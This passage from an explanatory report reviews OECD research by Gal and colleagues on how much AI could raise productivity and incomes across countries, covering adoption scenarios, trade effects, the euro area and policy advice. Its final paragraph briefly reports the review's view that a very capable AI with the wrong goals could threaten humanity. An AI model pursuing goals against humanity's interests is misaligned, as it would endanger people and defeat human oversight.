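Faster adoption answers only part of the objection, because it changes how many firms use AI but not what AI can do. With a task-level gain of 30% and half of all tasks exposed, TFP could rise by no more than 15% in a decade, even if every firm adopted AI. The MIT comparison includes a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues. Its most extreme scenario has the same exposure (50%) and adoption (60%) as Gal's fast scenario, but assumes that AI more than doubles output on a task. TFP then grows by an extra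 2.1 points a year until 2030, even after the gain is scaled down to labour's share.

Some evidence suggests that the gain grows as models improve. *Scaling laws for economic impacts* describes an experiment in which translators needed 12.3% less time for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. In a later experiment on other professional tasks, people using better models did not produce better work, although the quality of the AI's work on its own improved. The best models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. If that is typical, the next large gains will come from firms that hand over whole tasks to AI, which experiments on AI assistance do not measure.

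Very large time savings can also overstate AI's effect on output. *Task substitution and uplift* (2026), a note from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, starts from an estimate that people finish tasks 80% faster when they use the AI model Claude. A simple calculation turns this into about 17% more output. METR considers that too high because the savings come from jobs that people chose to give Claude, and similar jobs may benefit less.

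As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An estimate based on chatbots and coding assistants from 2023 or earlier therefore probably understates what AI can now do, at least in programming. Whether it also understates how much firms will gain from AI depends on how much of their work they reorganise.

Gal and his co-authors left robots out of the 2026 trade paper because they were unsure whether language models would soon lead to advances in robotics. General-purpose language models can now control robots to some extent. In November 2026, the best model tested by the firm Artificial Analysis succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid. That makes the robotics scenario more plausible, but the models are still far from working reliably on a building site.

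The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu mainly for this omission, arguing that even a modest change in how research is done could double productivity growth. The criticism applies equally to Gal's version. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, call their own median a lower bound for the same reason, though they add that weak competition among AI companies could lower the gains. Gal and his co-authors acknowledge that long-run growth depends on whether AI speeds up innovation, but their ten-year figures don't include this effect.

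### What US productivity figures show so far

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth rate is compatible with every estimate in the table, because nobody can observe how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

Gal's formula suggests that AI's effect on productivity should still be hard to see. If the share of US firms using AI in their core business rose from 4% to 6% in a year, TFP would rise by 30% × 50% × 2%, or 0.3%. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. The effect may even be negative at first. At the American Economic Association's 2026 session *AI and Productivity*, where Gal's team presented its estimates, Kristina McElheran and colleagues reported that American manufacturers tended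 to lose productivity when they first adopted industrial AI and to gain only later.

Industry-level data are more useful than the national total. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that US labour productivity had risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries accounted for most of the gain. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but AI adoption explained little of the overall improvement.

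Others already see AI's effect in the productivity figures. Imas changed his mind and took this view in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) attribute half of the 2% annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software and software research. Jona-Lasinio, who worked with Gal on the 2024 review, is a co-author. But software includes much more than AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT.

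Surveys of companies are also inconclusive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of corporate executives, found that they perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured, probably because gains take time to show up in revenue.

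## Which countries do they expect to gain most, and what do they advise governments?

Gal and his co-authors expect AI to raise incomes most in rich countries with large finance and IT industries, such as the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg. They expect some of the smallest gains in Mexico and Colombia. Differences in AI adoption explain more of the gap between countries than differences in industry, so most of their advice to governments is about helping firms adopt AI.

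### The G7 economies

The 2024 estimates covered only the United States. In June 2025, Filippucci and colleagues extended them to the rest of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. They assumed that AI helps with a given task equally in every country, so the estimates differ between countries only because AI exposure and adoption do.

Adoption is hard to compare across countries because national statistical offices ask about different uses of AI, over different periods, in firms of different sizes and industries. In Europe in 2024, for example, about 14% of firms used AI for some purpose, but only about 3% used it in their core business. Filippucci and colleagues adjusted the American, Canadian and EU survey results to measure regular use in the core business. The British and Japanese surveys were too different, so the team predicted adoption there from digital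 infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries.

They then projected adoption along slow, medium and fast paths, modelled on electricity, computers and mobile phones. Depending on the path, adoption by 2034 reaches 30% to 60% in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

With these rates, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which adopt AI more slowly and have a different mix of industries. The five most exposed industries are IT services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services such as law and accounting. They make up about a quarter of the US economy and 23% of the UK economy, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. Germany is therefore at a disadvantage even though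 its firms adopt AI about as fast as American ones.

### Adding international trade

The G7 estimates leave out what happens when AI makes a country's trading partners more productive. In *AI Meets Trade*, published in March 2026, Filippucci and colleagues therefore use a general equilibrium model that covers 76 countries and 45 industries. They report results for OECD and G20 countries, and measure the gain in real income per person, which is how much people can buy with what they earn. This can differ from the gain in productivity. If a country's export prices fall faster than its import prices, its people can buy less with what they produce.

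The table shows how many percentage points AI adds to annual growth in each scenario. The slow scenario also assumes that AI can help with fewer tasks.

| AI adoption | Labour productivity, G7 | Real income per person, OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2–0.4 | 0.03–0.4 |
| Medium (central case) | 0.5–1.0 | 0.1–0.95 |
| Fast | 0.8–1.3 | 0.2–1.2 |

In the central case, AI makes people about 10% richer after ten years in the country that gains most, and about 1% richer in the country that gains least. To separate the effect of adoption from that of industry mix, the team calculated what would happen if every country adopted AI at the US rate. AI would then add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth even in the countries that gain least, instead of 0.1.

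Trade affects these gains in three ways, and Mexico is an example of each:

- **Cheaper imports.** When AI lowers the cost of American software or financial services, Mexican firms and households pay less for them. In the Latin American countries, cheaper imports can be worth half of the total gain or more.
- **Export competitiveness.** Foreign producers that use AI can also undercut Mexican ones, which lose sales at home and abroad. This cancels part of what Mexican consumers gain.
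- **Learning from trading partners.** A Mexican firm that buys from American suppliers may pick up their uses of AI and adopt it sooner.

The main estimates leave out what countries learn about AI from each other. Gal and his co-authors added this learning in separate simulations. It made little difference when they assumed that knowledge of AI spreads as patented inventions do, but Mexico's gain tripled when they made the effect about six times as strong. They chose that strength so that adoption in Latin America would grow as much as in the EU countries that gain least, so the result illustrates the effect of fast learning but is not evidence that it will happen.

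Trade should also weaken the Baumol effect, because a country can import some of what its own slow-growing industries produce.

### What if one country does not adopt AI?

Cheaper imports bring much of the benefit, but in the team's model a country that doesn't use AI itself still gains little overall. The team ran the model once for each country, assuming that it didn't use AI while every other country did. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues report in a summary of the results that the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3% after a decade. Imports still become cheaper, but the country's own producers lose so much business that the two effects almost cancel out.

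The loss is especially large for countries that export what AI makes cheaper. The United Kingdom sells a lot of financial services and Israel a lot of IT services, and each loses about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness. Norway and Australia also do badly, because buyers of oil and minerals can easily switch to a cheaper supplier. Ireland loses a lot of export business too, but still gains 0.14 points because it imports so much.

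No OECD country is likely to avoid AI completely, so the experiment shows an extreme case. The loss also depends on how readily buyers switch between countries, which the team took from earlier research on tariffs. They say that different assumptions would affect these numbers more than they would affect the main estimates, but would not change the overall conclusion.

### How far to trust the country estimates

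The weakest input is current AI adoption. Comparable surveys exist only for the countries covered by Eurostat, Canada, Israel and the United States. For the rest, Gal and his co-authors predicted adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. Where those data were missing, they used little more than GDP per person and internet use. They conclude that AI is likely to widen income gaps between countries. For the countries with the least data, this conclusion follows partly from the method, which assumes that poorer countries use less AI.

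Their projections widen today's differences because every country follows the same S-shaped adoption curve, with late starters further back on it. An estimated 0.2% of Mexican firms and 7% of Irish firms now use AI in their core business. By 2034, the team projects adoption of 2% to 10% in Mexico and Colombia, compared with 30% to 60% in Ireland and other leading countries. Late starters could catch up faster by copying the leaders, or the obstacles that delayed them could hold them back for longer. The team assumes these two effects balance out.

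China and India are the most uncertain cases. The prediction method gives very low adoption rates for both, only 0.04% of firms in India. But several informal surveys suggest that adoption in both countries is about 50% higher than in the United States, which would put it at about 9.3%. Gal and his co-authors calculated results using both estimates but mostly discuss those based on the higher one, which give China and India gains of 0.4 to 1 point a year. That would put them close to the United States, so their ranking depends almost entirely on which adoption estimate is right.

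The trade data are from 2019. Trade in digital services has probably grown since then, which would make the estimates too low, while new trade barriers would make them too high.

The model also has no AI companies, and firms do not pay for the AI they use. This probably overstates the gains for countries that buy most of their AI from abroad, since some of those gains would go to foreign suppliers as fees. The model does not limit how much electricity data centres can get, either. In a rough check, the team found that the International Energy Agency's projections for data centres were broadly in line with the AI use the team assumed, but a national average can hide local shortages.

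Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) estimate a much smaller gain for the euro area. According to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026), they expect broad adoption to add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and slower adoption to add about half as much. In Gal's fast scenario, every G7 country gains at least 0.8 points, including Germany, France and Italy, which together produce most of the euro area's output. The two estimates may be based on different measures of productivity, but even if the ECB's figure refers to TFP, Gal's multiplier of 1.5 would raise it only to 0.45 to 0.6 points.

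The ECB's estimate may be too cautious. Boris Vujčić, who presented it in a speech on 4 December 2026, also said that more than half of euro area workers now use AI and that the typical user reports saving about three hours a week. Averaged across all workers, that is roughly 4% of a 40-hour week, as much as the ECB's higher estimate for the whole decade. Either workers overstate their savings, or little of the saved time becomes extra output, or the estimate is too low.

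### Advice to governments

Gal and his co-authors want governments to make it easier for firms to adopt AI. They recommend fast internet connections, data centres, a secure energy supply, and more training in AI, science and engineering. The evidence for these measures is mostly correlational. Countries with better infrastructure and skills use more AI, but they also tend to be richer and to have more of the industries that benefit from it. The case for local data centres seems weaker than the case for skills, because firms can rent computing power abroad. The team argues that nearby data centres give faster and more reliable access to the best models.

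They also recommend retraining and well-functioning capital markets, so that workers and money can move to where they are most useful. This follows from their work on the Baumol effect.

The team also advises governments to keep barriers to digital trade low and support open models, which anyone can download and run. Most countries will depend on AI developed elsewhere, so their firms need access to it. Lower barriers to trade in general would also bring cheaper imports and more chances to learn from other countries. The team also wants every country to use the same survey questions on AI, which would fix the biggest weakness in its estimates.

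Competition matters because the economic model assumes that AI companies pass on their savings to customers. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), including Gal, examined whether this was happening. Each month they listed the AI models that offered the best performance for their price. Over two years, prices adjusted for quality fell by 80%. On average, cheaper or better models replaced 30% of those on the list every month, and five or six developers alternated in the lead. About 60 cloud companies sold access to AI models, each typically offering models from five developers.

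This is good evidence that customers had a choice in those years, but that choice may not last. A few large companies control much of the data, computing power and talent that developers need, and they can use their existing customers to enter new markets. A year later, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) similarly concluded that competition between language models was strong but that the industry's structure still posed significant risks.

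The team's advice on infrastructure also relates to Gal's work on investment. *Business investment in the face of the digital transformation*, which Gal, Hooley and colleagues published in March 2026, shows that OECD firms increased their spending on hardware, software and databases faster than other investment, especially since the mid-2010s. Business investment grew faster in the United States than elsewhere in the OECD. Digital assets explain nearly nine tenths of that difference, which does not seem to be due only to a few big technology companies. If AI needs the same kind of equipment, the United States starts with an advantage that the trade model includes only indirectly, through adoption. The study describes what firms bought but leaves the reasons, including the role of policy, to later work.

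### Does the OECD use these estimates?

There is no clear sign that the OECD has built Gal's estimates into its 2026 economic outlooks. The OECD economist Geoff Barnard said in an undated Capital Brief article, *The OECD is 'essentially agnostic' on the impact of AI*, that the organisation's long-run projections included no productivity boost from AI, though that may have changed since. Gal and his co-authors warn against simply adding their figures to existing forecasts, because forecasters usually already assume some technological progress.

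The work has had some influence within the OECD. The trade paper is part of an organisation-wide project on AI, and the OECD's 2026 compendium of productivity statistics cites the investment paper. In Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation* (2026), OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann argued that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards if Europe moved quickly to support adoption. Gal's team gives similar advice, but that does not show that Cormann relied on their numbers.

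### What they say about AI's risks

Gal and his co-authors mostly discuss risks that could reduce the economic gains. In the trade paper, Filippucci and colleagues mention manipulative algorithms, addictive content and cyberattacks that use AI, but they do not estimate the possible damage. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) also discusses market concentration and algorithmic collusion, in which competing firms' pricing software keeps prices high, possibly without any agreement between people.

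Their models hold the share of people in work constant, so they cannot show whether AI will cause unemployment. In their 2024 review, Gal and his co-authors considered the possibility of mass unemployment but saw no immediate risk that AI would fully automate whole occupations. They suggested retraining, changes to unemployment insurance and more progressive taxes to help workers who lose out.

The same review has a short passage on AI that surpasses human abilities. Citing other researchers, Gal and his co-authors wrote that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence, and that this might justify slowing its development or regulating it tightly. Gal does not seem to have made a public statement of his own on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
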